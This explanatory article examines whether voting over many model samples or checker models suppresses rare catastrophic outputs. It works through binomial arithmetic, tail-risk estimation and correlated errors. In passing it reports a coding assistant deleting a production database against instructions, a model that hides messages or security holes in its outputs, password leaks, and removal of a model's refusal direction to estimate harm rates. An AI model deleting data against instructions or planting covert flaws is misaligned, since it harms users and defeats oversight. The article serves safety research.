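# Can aggregating many model samples suppress rare catastrophic outputs?

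## What does it mean to aggregate samples, and what makes an output a rare catastrophe?

Most AI systems produce one output for each input and act on it. With aggregation, the system instead asks one model the same thing several times, or asks several models once each, and a fixed rule turns the results into a single output or a decision to return nothing. Developers mostly do this to get more answers right. It also appeals as a safety measure, because harmless outputs should outvote a disastrous one that turns up very rarely. Whether they do depends a good deal on what "rarely" means, and the word covers very different situations.

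A sample is one output drawn at random from a model for a given input. A voter is anything whose output counts towards the joint decision, whether a sample, a model or a judge. The aggregate is the voters together with the rule that combines their outputs.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. This process is called sampling, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, cites it as the reason ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question. The model computes each new set of scores from the text so far, including the token just drawn, so an unlikely draw near the beginning can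 change everything after it. For example, a reply to a dangerous request may almost always open with "I can't" but very rarely open with "Sure", and the text that follows "Sure" tends to comply with the request.

A setting called temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are sampled. The software divides the tokens' scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If a token is a thousand times less likely than the most likely token at temperature 1, it is a million times less likely at temperature 0.5 and only about 32 times less likely at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

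The failure probability p(x) is the chance that one sample is catastrophic on a particular input x. It is the sum of the probabilities of all the catastrophic outputs to x. If p(x) is one in 10,000, then 10,000 runs of the same input give, on average, one catastrophic output. A tester who tries the input twenty times has a 99.8% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who tries it 10,000 times still has about a 37% chance. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found such inputs for safety-trained models, with a harmful output appearing only after 10,000 or more samples.

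Setting the temperature to 0 does not rule out harmful outputs. If the path of likeliest tokens leads to one, greedy decoding returns it every time. Commercial services are also not fully repeatable at temperature 0. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the main reason Thinking Machines found, which is that server load varies, and with it the number of requests in each batch. A different batch size can affect rounding slightly, which is enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents (models that act through software tools) five times on each task, at temperature 0 wherever the provider offered the setting. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run.

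### One in a million, a million times a day

If a model answers a million queries a day, and each query has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, the model produces one harmful output a day on average. Angell and colleagues give this example in a footnote, but they equate the average with the chance of at least one harmful output on a given day, which isn't quite right. That chance is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, and over a week it passes 99.9%. A million queries a day is a small deployment. At a billion a day, the same rate gives a thousand harmful outputs a day on average.

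A catastrophic output is one whose harm is so large that even a very low rate of it matters, and tail risk is the risk from such rare, severe outcomes. One in a million would be a very good rate for most errors. At that rate, an error that costs $100 adds a hundredth of a cent to the cost of the average query, but one that costs $1 billion adds $1,000. Older branches of engineering set their targets accordingly. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also give a less severe example from AI, in which a Replit coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it.

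Ordinary tests have trouble detecting rates this low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that replays real conversations with a new model before its release, which is about as close to real use as a test can get. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. New kinds of misaligned behaviour, for which nobody has yet written a detector, must be more common to be detected. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) puts the detectable rate for these at about 0.003%, or one in 33,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a test of one million.

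### Three kinds of rarity

In rarity among samples, the input is ordinary, p(x) is small, and the harmful output is a bad draw. For example, a pharmacist who has filled the same repeat prescription correctly for years might one day pick up the wrong bottle, but would almost certainly get it right on a second try. People usually have this case in mind when they propose a vote, and it is where a vote has the best chance of working, because the next draw will probably be a good one.

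A navigation app with an old map may still show a bridge that has been demolished. The app gives correct directions on almost every trip, but it sends every driver on one road into the river, and asking it five times makes no difference. This failure is rare among inputs, because p(x) is close to zero nearly everywhere and close to one in a few places. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) isolated this kind of failure by using greedy decoding throughout, so that each prompt had one fixed response and only the choice of prompt was random. They generated prompts from random numbers and estimated how often the response ran to an extreme length or fell into degenerate repetition. To estimate the probability of the rarest cases, they raised the severity threshold in steps, estimated the probability of getting from each step to the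 next, and multiplied these probabilities.

Eshra and colleagues obtained probabilities that varied substantially with the distribution of prompts. How rare an input is depends on who is asking, and someone who has found an input that triggers a catastrophic output can submit it repeatedly.

A catastrophic output can also be rare because few models produce it, even if those models produce it often. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses this sort of case. One model in a set may hide secret messages in its pictures, or plant a security hole in its code, so well that nobody can detect it by examining the output, and the owner of the set doesn't know which model is at fault. Drawing more samples from that model is useless. Comparing it with the others may help if they don't share the fault, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their method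 returns unsafe outputs if every model in the set is unsafe on a given prompt.

These differences don't show up in an overall failure rate. Suppose one model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every input, while another always fails on one input in a million and never fails on the rest. Over a long period, both produce the same number of harmful outputs, but resampling can correct nearly all of the first model's failures and none of the second's.

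Real models lie somewhere between these extremes. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work with what they call the elicitation probability, which is p(x) for whatever behaviour the tester has in mind. Over n queries with one sample each, the chance of at least one bad output is

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

Many queries have a small but non-zero p(x), and these small risks can add up over a large deployment, but much of the total risk often comes from the few queries with the largest values. Angell and colleagues found that a harmless rewording can shift p(x) by several orders of magnitude, so a dangerous query can look much like an ordinary one. A count of incidents therefore reveals little about how much of the risk came from many low-risk queries and how much from a few high-risk ones. Rerunning the input behind an incident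 a few hundred times is more informative. If the harmful output keeps recurring, the input was the problem, and if it never recurs, the original output was probably an unlucky sample.

### Rules for combining outputs

The simplest aggregation rules count votes. A majority vote returns the output that more than half of the voters gave, and a plurality vote returns the most frequent output, even if it has only three votes out of ten. Self-consistency is plurality voting over the final answers sampled from one language model.

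Counting identical outputs only works when samples can match exactly. For numbers that differ slightly, the aggregate can be the median, or middle value. If five sampled doses are 10, 10, 11, 12 and 1,000 milligrams, the mean is about 209 and the median is 11. Essays and robot movements have no obvious middle value, but if the distance between two outputs can be measured, the aggregate can be the medoid, the sample with the smallest total distance to the others.

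A more cautious rule requires the samples to agree and otherwise abstains, by returning nothing, refusing, or handing the case to a person. Kalai and colleagues explain the appeal by comparing agreement to a "jinx", when two people blurt out the same word. If two models independently produce the same output, then even if one of them is malicious, the other would have produced it anyway. A rule that always abstains is perfectly safe but useless, so a safety figure for any rule that can abstain means little without the rule's abstention rate.

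The remaining rules rely on models' judgement. On a judge panel, several models vote on whether a candidate output is acceptable, or on which of several candidates is best. In a debate, models criticise one another's answers before they, or a separate judge, settle on one.

### Triple redundancy

Majority voting is much older than language models. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a dependable machine out of parts that sometimes fail. He proposed feeding the same information into several identical machines and accepting the result that most of them give. The basic construction has three copies and a small voting device. If each copy is wrong with probability η and the voting device fails with probability ε, the combined result is wrong with probability at most ε + 3η². With a perfect voting device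 and copies that fail once in 10,000 times, this bound is about one failure in 33 million.

Von Neumann's result requires that the copies' errors be independent and that all copies give the same output when they work properly. Without these conditions, his bound is only ε + 3η, which is worse than using a single copy. Both conditions are hard to meet with language models, because samples from one model share that model's flaws, and two good essays on the same subject will not match word for word.

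Ten years later Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, developed the idea for space and military computers, which may be impractical to repair during operation. If each module works with probability R, and the modules fail independently, a two-out-of-three vote works with probability 3R² − 2R³. Voting therefore raises a reliability of 0.99 to 0.9997 but lowers a reliability of 0.4 to 0.352, and the break-even point is 0.5. Lyons and Vanderkulk recommended redundancy as a supplement to reliable parts, and warned that it is of little use, or even detrimental, in a system that is already unreliable.

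Voting among copies of a circuit was meant to handle components that break. Three copies mostly break at different times, so it was reasonable to assume at first that their failures were independent. But a mistake in the circuit diagram would be in all three copies, so voting could not correct it. Alignment researchers hope voting can also make AI agents more reliable, an approach they call reliability amplification. It has to deal with both independent failures and mistakes shared by every copy.

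### Why better accuracy need not mean less tail risk

Rabanser and colleagues complain that most evaluations of AI agents report a mean success rate. This measure counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. It also comes from a small number of runs. One of their two benchmarks has 165 tasks, so running each task five times gives 825 runs per model. A failure with a rate of one in 10,000 has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once in 825 runs.

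Rabanser and colleagues found that across 15 models and 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a good deal, while an overall reliability score, built from consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. They deliberately kept safety out of that score because, they argue, an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. On the separate safety measures, the most recent models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones. Catastrophic failures may well be getting rarer too, but nobody could tell that from the accuracy figures.

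Majority voting can improve accuracy while making catastrophes more frequent. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no decisions. On nearly all inputs it makes a harmless mistake 20% of the time. On one input in 100,000 the wrong decision is catastrophic, and the model makes it 60% of the time. Taking the majority of three independent samples cuts the ordinary error rate from 20% to 10.4%, but raises the error rate on the dangerous inputs from 60% to 64.8%, because the wrong answer was already the more likely one. A benchmark would show accuracy rising from about 80% to about 90%, even though catastrophes increase from 6 to about 6.5 per million queries.

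## How much does voting help when samples fail independently?

A majority vote fails only when more than half of the voters fail. The chance of that is easy to calculate if the voters fail independently, meaning that on a given input, one voter's failure makes another's no more likely. Separate random draws from one model on the same input meet this condition, but p, the chance that each draw fails, can differ greatly between inputs.

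### The arithmetic of a majority

Take three voters that each fail 1% of the time. The chance that two particular voters fail while the third succeeds is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, and there are three ways to pick the two. The chance that all three fail is 0.01³. The total is 0.000298, so the majority fails about 0.03% of the time. For any odd number of voters n, the same reasoning gives

P(majority fails) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from (n + 1)/2 to n,

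where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i voters out of n. The formula treats failing voters as if they all returned the same bad output. If their bad outputs differ, there may be no majority for any of them, and the true rate of bad results is lower.

With five voters, the 1% failure rate falls to about 0.001%, and with seven it falls to about one in 3 million. Each extra pair of voters divides the rate by between 25 and 30, so it falls exponentially with n. Voting reduces the rate by a larger factor when failures are rarer. For small p, the result is roughly 3p² with three voters and 10p³ with five, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 becomes one in 100 billion with five voters. That figure is not credible for a real system, because a flaw that made all five voters fail together on just one input in a million would cause 100,000 times as many failures as the formula predicts.

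Voting reduces failures only if p, the rate at which each voter fails, is below one half. If each voter fails 60% of the time, a majority of five fails about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 fails about 98% of the time. The threshold comes from Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem, and *Odds Law* (2026) states it as a bound. When p is below one half, a majority of n voters fails with probability at most exp(−2n(½ − p)²), and when p is above one half, the same expression limits the chance that the majority is right. The bound is very loose for rare failures (for five voters that each fail 1% of the time, it gives 9%, against a true 0.001%), but it shows that the distance from one half matters as much as the number of voters. For example, 101 voters only reduce an error rate of 49% to about 42%.

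### When the most frequent answer is the bad one

The one-half threshold applies to a choice between two outcomes. With many possible answers, one can win a plurality vote with far less than half the votes. This often helps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, points out that a right answer with a probability of only 30% can still win if the wrong votes are split among many answers.

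The same arithmetic can favour a bad answer. Suppose a model gives one bad answer 30% of the time and seven acceptable answers 10% of the time each. A single sample is acceptable 70% of the time. But the acceptable answers compete with one another for votes. If the aggregate breaks ties at random, the bad answer wins about 34% of the time with three samples and 43% with five. For larger numbers, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) supplies a useful bound. If the leading answer has probability u and a rival has probability v, the chance that the rival draws level or overtakes it in n samples is at most

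(1 − (√u − √v)²)ⁿ.

Here u is 0.3 and v is 0.1. Summing the bound over the seven rivals shows that the bad answer wins at least 97% of the time with 100 samples. More sampling makes the vote return this wrong answer more consistently.

If the voting procedure could instead identify the seven acceptable answers and count them together, the bad answer would face a 70% majority and would win only 16% of the time with five votes. For safety, voting on whether an output is acceptable can therefore be better than voting on which output is best.

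### Requiring more than a majority

Some actions, such as deleting a database, are dangerous enough to justify a stricter rule, which might require approval from at least k of n voters. Raising k makes the aggregate less likely to approve a harmful action but more likely to refuse a harmless one. In the table, each voter is assumed to approve 1% of harmful actions and refuse 5% of harmless ones.

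| Approvals needed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 1 in 1 million | 14% |
| 4 of 5 | 1 in 20 million | 2.3% |

Requiring all three voters to approve an action lets through only one harmful action in a million, but it also blocks about one harmless action in seven. That may be tolerable for a monthly action that a person can review, but an agent that needed approval for every step would be unworkable. Requiring four approvals out of five lets through fewer harmful actions and also blocks fewer harmless ones, because a single refusal no longer blocks the action, but it needs two more voters.

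*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) turns k-of-n approval into a complete procedure called Repeated Checking with Regeneration. A generator language model drafts a response, and n copies of a checker, also a language model, judge the draft separately. If at least k approve, the system returns the draft. Otherwise it discards the draft, the generator writes a new one, and the checking starts again.

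Let b be the share of drafts that are bad, and let A_bad and A_good be the chances that a bad or a good draft collects k approvals, which the binomial formula gives. Among the responses that the system returns, the share of bad ones is

b × A_bad / (b × A_bad + (1 − b) × A_good).

The average cost, in units of one draft, is

(1 + n × c) / (b × A_bad + (1 − b) × A_good),

where c is the cost of one check relative to one draft. The denominator is the chance that a draft passes, so the cost includes all the drafts that the system throws away.

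Watts and Sokol tried this on two tasks chosen because the generator often failed them. In the first, GPT-4o-mini solved a maths problem, and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong answer. The model's final answer was wrong 62% of the time, and a plain vote over its answers would probably have raised that rate. The checkers were given only the problem and the final answer, without the user's pressure. Using six of them cut the failure rate to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked response. In the second task, a customer service bot running on GPT-3.5 had to keep a password secret from a user who asked an effective trick question. It had leaked the password in 11 of 50 trials. With checking, 32 of 1,000 returned responses leaked it.

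The paper gives the threshold in both experiments as four approvals out of six, but its predictions match its formulas only if three approvals were enough. That would fit the rule in the 2024 version of the paper, where four disapprovals triggered a new draft.

For the password task, the formula predicted a failure rate of 2.2%, just below the 95% confidence interval around the measured 3.2%. Watts and Sokol attribute this kind of underestimate to their use of one average approval rate for all bad drafts, when some are much more convincing than others. The error can be very large under strict voting rules. Suppose the average bad draft wins approval from 18.4% of checkers, as in the password task. If that were true of every bad draft, six checkers would unanimously approve about one in 26,000. If instead a fifth of the bad drafts fooled 92% of checkers and the rest fooled none, the average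 would be the same, but six checkers would unanimously approve about 12% of all bad drafts, even though they still vote independently on each one.

A second estimate, which used a separate approval rate for each draft in the sample, predicted 4.2%. For the password task, the simple formula implies that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 41 times as much as an unchecked response, while the second estimate implies 160 times as much. Even the second estimate is extrapolated from 11 bad drafts, which are too few to show whether, for example, one bad draft in a thousand would fool nearly every checker. At very strict thresholds, such drafts would account for almost all the remaining failures. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as cost increases if the response that checkers approve most often is safe, but they concede that nobody can fully guarantee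 this condition when the number of possible responses is astronomically large.

### Self-consistency, then and now

The best-known use of voting with language models was to improve accuracy, not safety. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out their reasoning before answering, then took a plurality vote over 40 samples instead of one answer from greedy decoding. They expected correct lines of reasoning to converge on one answer and mistakes to scatter. The accuracy of Google's PaLM model rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. It also rose from 35.8% to 48.3% on a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, where the model was usually wrong, so the one-half threshold did not apply.

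These gains were large, but much smaller than one would expect from independence alone. If every sample had a 56.5% chance of being right on every GSM8K problem, and the wrong answers were spread over many values, a vote over 40 samples would have solved nearly all the problems. The vote still missed a quarter of them, probably because the model's most likely answer was wrong on most of those.

Stronger models make fewer errors for voting to correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and used a second model to pick the most consistent answer instead of counting votes. Accuracy rose from 98% with one sample to 99.2% with three and 99.6% with fifteen. Loo considers this a poor return for about fifteen times the compute. The error rate still fell fivefold, from 2% to 0.4%, though that difference is only a handful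 of problems. With three samples the error rate was 0.8%, well above the binomial prediction of about 0.1%.

On harder questions, voting can raise average accuracy while making a correct answer less likely on most of them. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised one model's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% and the other's from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second. The averages rose only because accuracy improved a lot on a minority of questions. On the worst question, the first model's chance of a correct answer fell by 47 percentage points.

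How often wrong answers match also affects voting, and seems to depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on MATH-500, the chance rose from 30% to 49%. This hurts plurality voting, which relies on wrong answers being spread out. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Giving more weight to confident samples did not significantly beat a plain count in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

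### Voting at every step

Errors compound over a long task. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a 100-step run is free of errors 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step run about 0.004% of the time. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that this calculation exaggerates the problem for ordinary text, where most errors are harmless and only a few words are decisive. It is still a fair description of tasks in which every step must be right.

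Voting over complete runs fails at 1,000 steps because almost no run is correct. Voting at each step instead raises the chance of an error-free run to about 74% with three voters per step and 99% with five.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this idea to an extreme with a system called MAKER. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used a separate model call for each vote on each move, and it got every move right with gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model even then.

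Its voting rule has no fixed number of voters. The system keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a single wrong answer competes with the right one, the wrong answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

If each sample is wrong with probability p = 1% and the system samples until one answer leads by k = 3 votes, it picks a wrong answer about once in a million times, while a fixed vote of three fails once in 3,400. The system does better because it draws extra samples when the votes conflict. Conflicts are rare, so the average number of samples stays close to three. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If the model errs once in 1,000 moves, which is roughly what Meyerson and colleagues measured for responses of normal length, a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of finishing their million-move task without an error,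 and a lead of three, which they used, gives 99.9%.

They also discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format, since both were signs of a confused model. This barely changed the average error rate but noticeably reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Without the filter, these double errors were far more common than they would be if errors were independent and equally likely on every move. One move took 18 votes because, as the sample responses show, the model sometimes read a list of disks from the wrong end and mistook the bottom disk for the top one. The responses with this mistake chose the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so they counted as two different answers. That split may well have helped the correct answer pull ahead.

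The task suited the method unusually well. The prompt contained the full strategy, so the model only had to apply a rule. Cognizant's announcement, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes MAKER as executing a known plan. Each step was tiny and had exactly one right answer, and the software could compare answers character by character. The error rate was low on nearly every move. Each call saw only the strategy, the previous move and the current position, so confused reasoning in one call could not carry over to the next.

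Agents ordinarily work from a growing history of their own actions. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports on 2,620 agent runs in which people had marked every step as correct or incorrect. After a wrong step, the next step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Voters that all start from the same faulty history are likely to fail together.

Even when steps are isolated, a few difficult ones can make the method fail. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same rule, with a lead of three votes, to a puzzle in which two blocks of checkers swap places. With 11 pieces in each block (143 moves), voting raised the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini from 14% to 76%. With 12 pieces (168 moves), the success rate with voting was only 16%. Most moves were still easy, but the model was wrong more than half the time on a few, so additional votes on those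 moves only reinforced the error. When the votes on a move disagreed, *LEAD* had the model plan eight moves ahead from the current position and from earlier ones, then voted over those plans instead. This raised the success rate with 12 pieces to 56%.

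## When does resampling a single model stop helping?

Samples from one model are independent only for a fixed input. If the input is unknown, a failure suggests that it is a difficult one, so the next sample is more likely to fail too. Similarly, tosses of a given coin are independent, but if the coin was drawn from a bag of differently weighted coins, a run of heads suggests that it favours heads.

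The binomial formula for a majority vote therefore applies to each input separately. Let Bₙ(p) be the chance that a majority of n voters fails when each fails with probability p. Over all the inputs that a system receives, the vote's failure rate is

Fₙ = E[Bₙ(p(x))],

where E is the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. Putting the average failure rate into the binomial formula gives a different and usually much too hopeful number. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derived the equivalent formula for accuracy when there are two possible answers, and worked out what happens as n grows. Because voting helps when p(x) is below one half and hurts when it is above, the failure rate with many samples tends to the share of inputs above that threshold. (An input at exactly one half goes on failing half the time.) No amount of further sampling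 gets below that floor.

When there are more than two possible answers, the floor is the share of inputs whose most probable answer is bad. This follows from a short proof in *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025).

### Four systems with the same failure rate

Each system in the table, when sampled once per query, fails on one query in a thousand, or 1,000 per million, so a test that runs each input once cannot distinguish them.

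| Source of the failures | Failures per million, three votes | Failures per million, very many votes | Failures that recur on a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input fails 0.1% of the time | 3 | 0 | 0.1% |
| One input in 1,000 always fails | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% |
| One input in 500 fails half the time | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| One input in 600 fails 60% of the time | 1,080 | 1,667 | 60% |

Voting helps only the first system. When an input fails half the time, the majority vote also fails half the time, so voting helps no more than it does on inputs that always fail.

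Rerunning the failed inputs would distinguish most of these systems. The share of failures that recur, given in the last column, is E[p(x)²] / E[p(x)]. But even when that share is low, a few inputs that always fail can limit how much voting helps. For example, if one input in 10,000 always fails and all the others fail 0.09% of the time, the single-sample rate is again 1,000 per million, and only about 10% of failures recur. A majority vote over three samples cuts the rate to about 102 per million, but adding more votes can remove only about two more. If the failures are catastrophic, the remaining 100 per million are far too many.

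### When more votes lower accuracy

A system can also improve with a few votes and then get worse with more. Suppose half the inputs are easy, with each sample right 85% of the time, and half are hard, with each sample right 40% of the time. One sample is right on 62.5% of inputs and a majority of three on 64.6%, but a majority of 101 is right on only about 51%. Accuracy on the easy inputs soon nears 100%, while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling. Chen and colleagues' formula for the best number of votes gives about four here.

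Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now an old model, fact-check 500 claims. As they increased the number of calls per claim from 2 to 1,000, accuracy first rose and then fell. On one of the hard claims, the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and the same wrong verdict 56% of the time.

It is hard to identify the questions on which voting helps, and so to vote only on those. Bahuguna, whose two small models lost accuracy on most science questions under voting, tried using agreement as a guide. If at least 75% of the first eight samples agreed, the system returned their answer. Otherwise, it took a vote of 64 samples. This saved samples, but accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of that from a 64-sample vote on every question. Even when at least three quarters of all its samples agreed, the better of the two models was right only 52.5% of the time.

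These experiments count every wrong answer equally. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether voting prevents dangerous errors. It uses 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, for which a radiologist marked the wrong options that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. For eight models, it compares one greedy answer with a vote, usually over 20 samples. When the models saw only the question, voting cut the rate of high-risk errors from 9.4% to 9.1%. In about three quarters of the high-risk errors that remained after voting, the samples strongly agreed, so abstaining when the samples disagreed would have missed most of them.

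The error rate was 9% and the test used exam questions, so we can infer little from this result about a one-in-a-million failure. It does show that dangerous errors can persist through resampling as much as ordinary ones.

### How often is a harmful reply just bad luck?

Angell and colleagues studied much rarer failures. They sent 313 openly harmful requests, without any jailbreak (wording designed to defeat a model's safety training), to five small open models. For each request, they generated one greedy response and 10,000 random samples at temperature 1. A judge model scored the responses from 0 to 1, and they counted a response as harmful if it scored at least 0.75.

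| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did. After about 1,000 samples per request, the order had reversed.

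With so many samples, the judge's mistakes matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would find a "harmful" response to about 63% of requests even if the model refused every time. The figure for Olmo limits how common such false alarms can be, at least for that model. If they were spread evenly over its requests, they happened at most about once in 50,000 responses. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible, and some of the responses behind the larger figures may have been harmless.

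Sampling 10,000 responses to every request is expensive, and it still misses anything much rarer than one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues therefore also used importance sampling, a standard way of estimating the probability of rare events. They compared each model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests, took the average difference as the direction associated with refusal, and partly removed that direction while the model ran. This produced an unsafe version of the model that complied much more often. They sampled from the unsafe version and gave each harmful response the weight

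P(response | original model) / P(response | unsafe version).

If the unsafe version is a thousand times more likely than the original to write a particular harmful response, that response gets a weight of one thousandth. Harmless responses count as zero, and the average over all the samples estimates p(x) for the original model. The estimate is unreliable if a few samples have enormous weights. To prevent this, Angell and colleagues mixed the two models' token probabilities and could let the unsafe version write only the opening of a response and the original write the rest.

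The method can estimate a p(x) of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and its estimates matched the brute-force counts for most requests. Some estimates are as low as five in a trillion, too low to confirm by any feasible count. The method also needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed commercial model.

Angell and colleagues then had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target. For Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobia had a p(x) of about one in a million, but its most dangerous rewording had a p(x) of 0.19. Rewording the same request raised p(x) from about one in 8 million to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B, and from one in 5,000 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B.

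The study did not test voting, so the estimates here are inferences from its numbers. They assume a rule that can sort responses into harmful and harmless and return one of the more common kind. Most of the requests that produced a harmful response in 10,000 samples had a harmless greedy response, and for many of them p(x) was probably small. Voting should work very well on those. The dangerous rewordings are much harder, because a majority of three would still return a harmful response about 9% of the time at a p(x) of 0.19 and 43% of the time at 0.45. Getting that rate below one in a million would take nearly 50 votes at 0.19 and more than 2,000 at 0.45.

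Such wordings can account for almost all of the risk. Suppose users are equally likely to choose any of 25 wordings of a request, and p(x) is 0.19 for one wording and one in a million for each of the others. A single sample fails on 0.76% of queries, and a majority vote of three fails on 0.38%. The vote only halves failures on the dangerous wording, and although it nearly eliminates them on the other 24, those contributed very little to the total.

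### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into bias, the systematic part that remains after averaging repeated runs, and variance, the random part that changes between runs. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has bias, and one whose readings jump around the true weight has variance. Averaging ten readings helps only with the second scale.

For a failure that either happens or doesn't, the division is simple. Score a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The average squared error is then p, which splits into

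p = p² + p(1 − p),

with p² as the squared bias and p(1 − p) as the variance. At p = 0.001, 99.9% of the error is variance, and at p = 0.6 only 40% is. Averaged over inputs, the share due to bias is E[p(x)²] / E[p(x)], the same quantity as the share of failures that recur on a rerun.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of decomposition to study how advanced AI is likely to go wrong. A system that consistently pursues a wrong goal would show bias, while one that fails in a different way each time (a "hot mess") would show variance. The paper defines error-incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It measures this share in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, using at least 30 samples per question on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety.

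The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. This was partly because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, but even among responses to the same question, the longer half showed more incoherence than the shorter half, at similar accuracy. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more systematic on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

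Hägele and colleagues also drew 320 samples from o4-mini on each science question and averaged the answer probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias stayed the same. A majority vote, unlike an average, can change the bias, because it pushes p(x) towards 0 or 1. With p(x) = 0.6, a single sample has a squared bias of 0.36 and a variance of 0.24. A majority vote of 101 samples nearly always fails, so its error is larger and comes almost entirely from bias.

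This is fairly good news for resampling on long, difficult tasks, where more of the error seems to be random, but there are two large qualifications. First, Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent usually cannot reset its environment and try again, so a vote on its actions has to take place before it carries any of them out. Second, incoherence is a share of the total error, in which everyday mistakes far outnumber disasters, so a model could be incoherent overall and still do the same terrible thing every time on a handful of inputs.

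### Mistakes that repeat

On shorter questions, many of the remaining mistakes repeat across samples. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. This fits what Hägele and colleagues found for easy questions, and it means that voting can't correct a growing share of the errors as models get larger. However, Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and some of these errors might have varied more at a temperature of 1.

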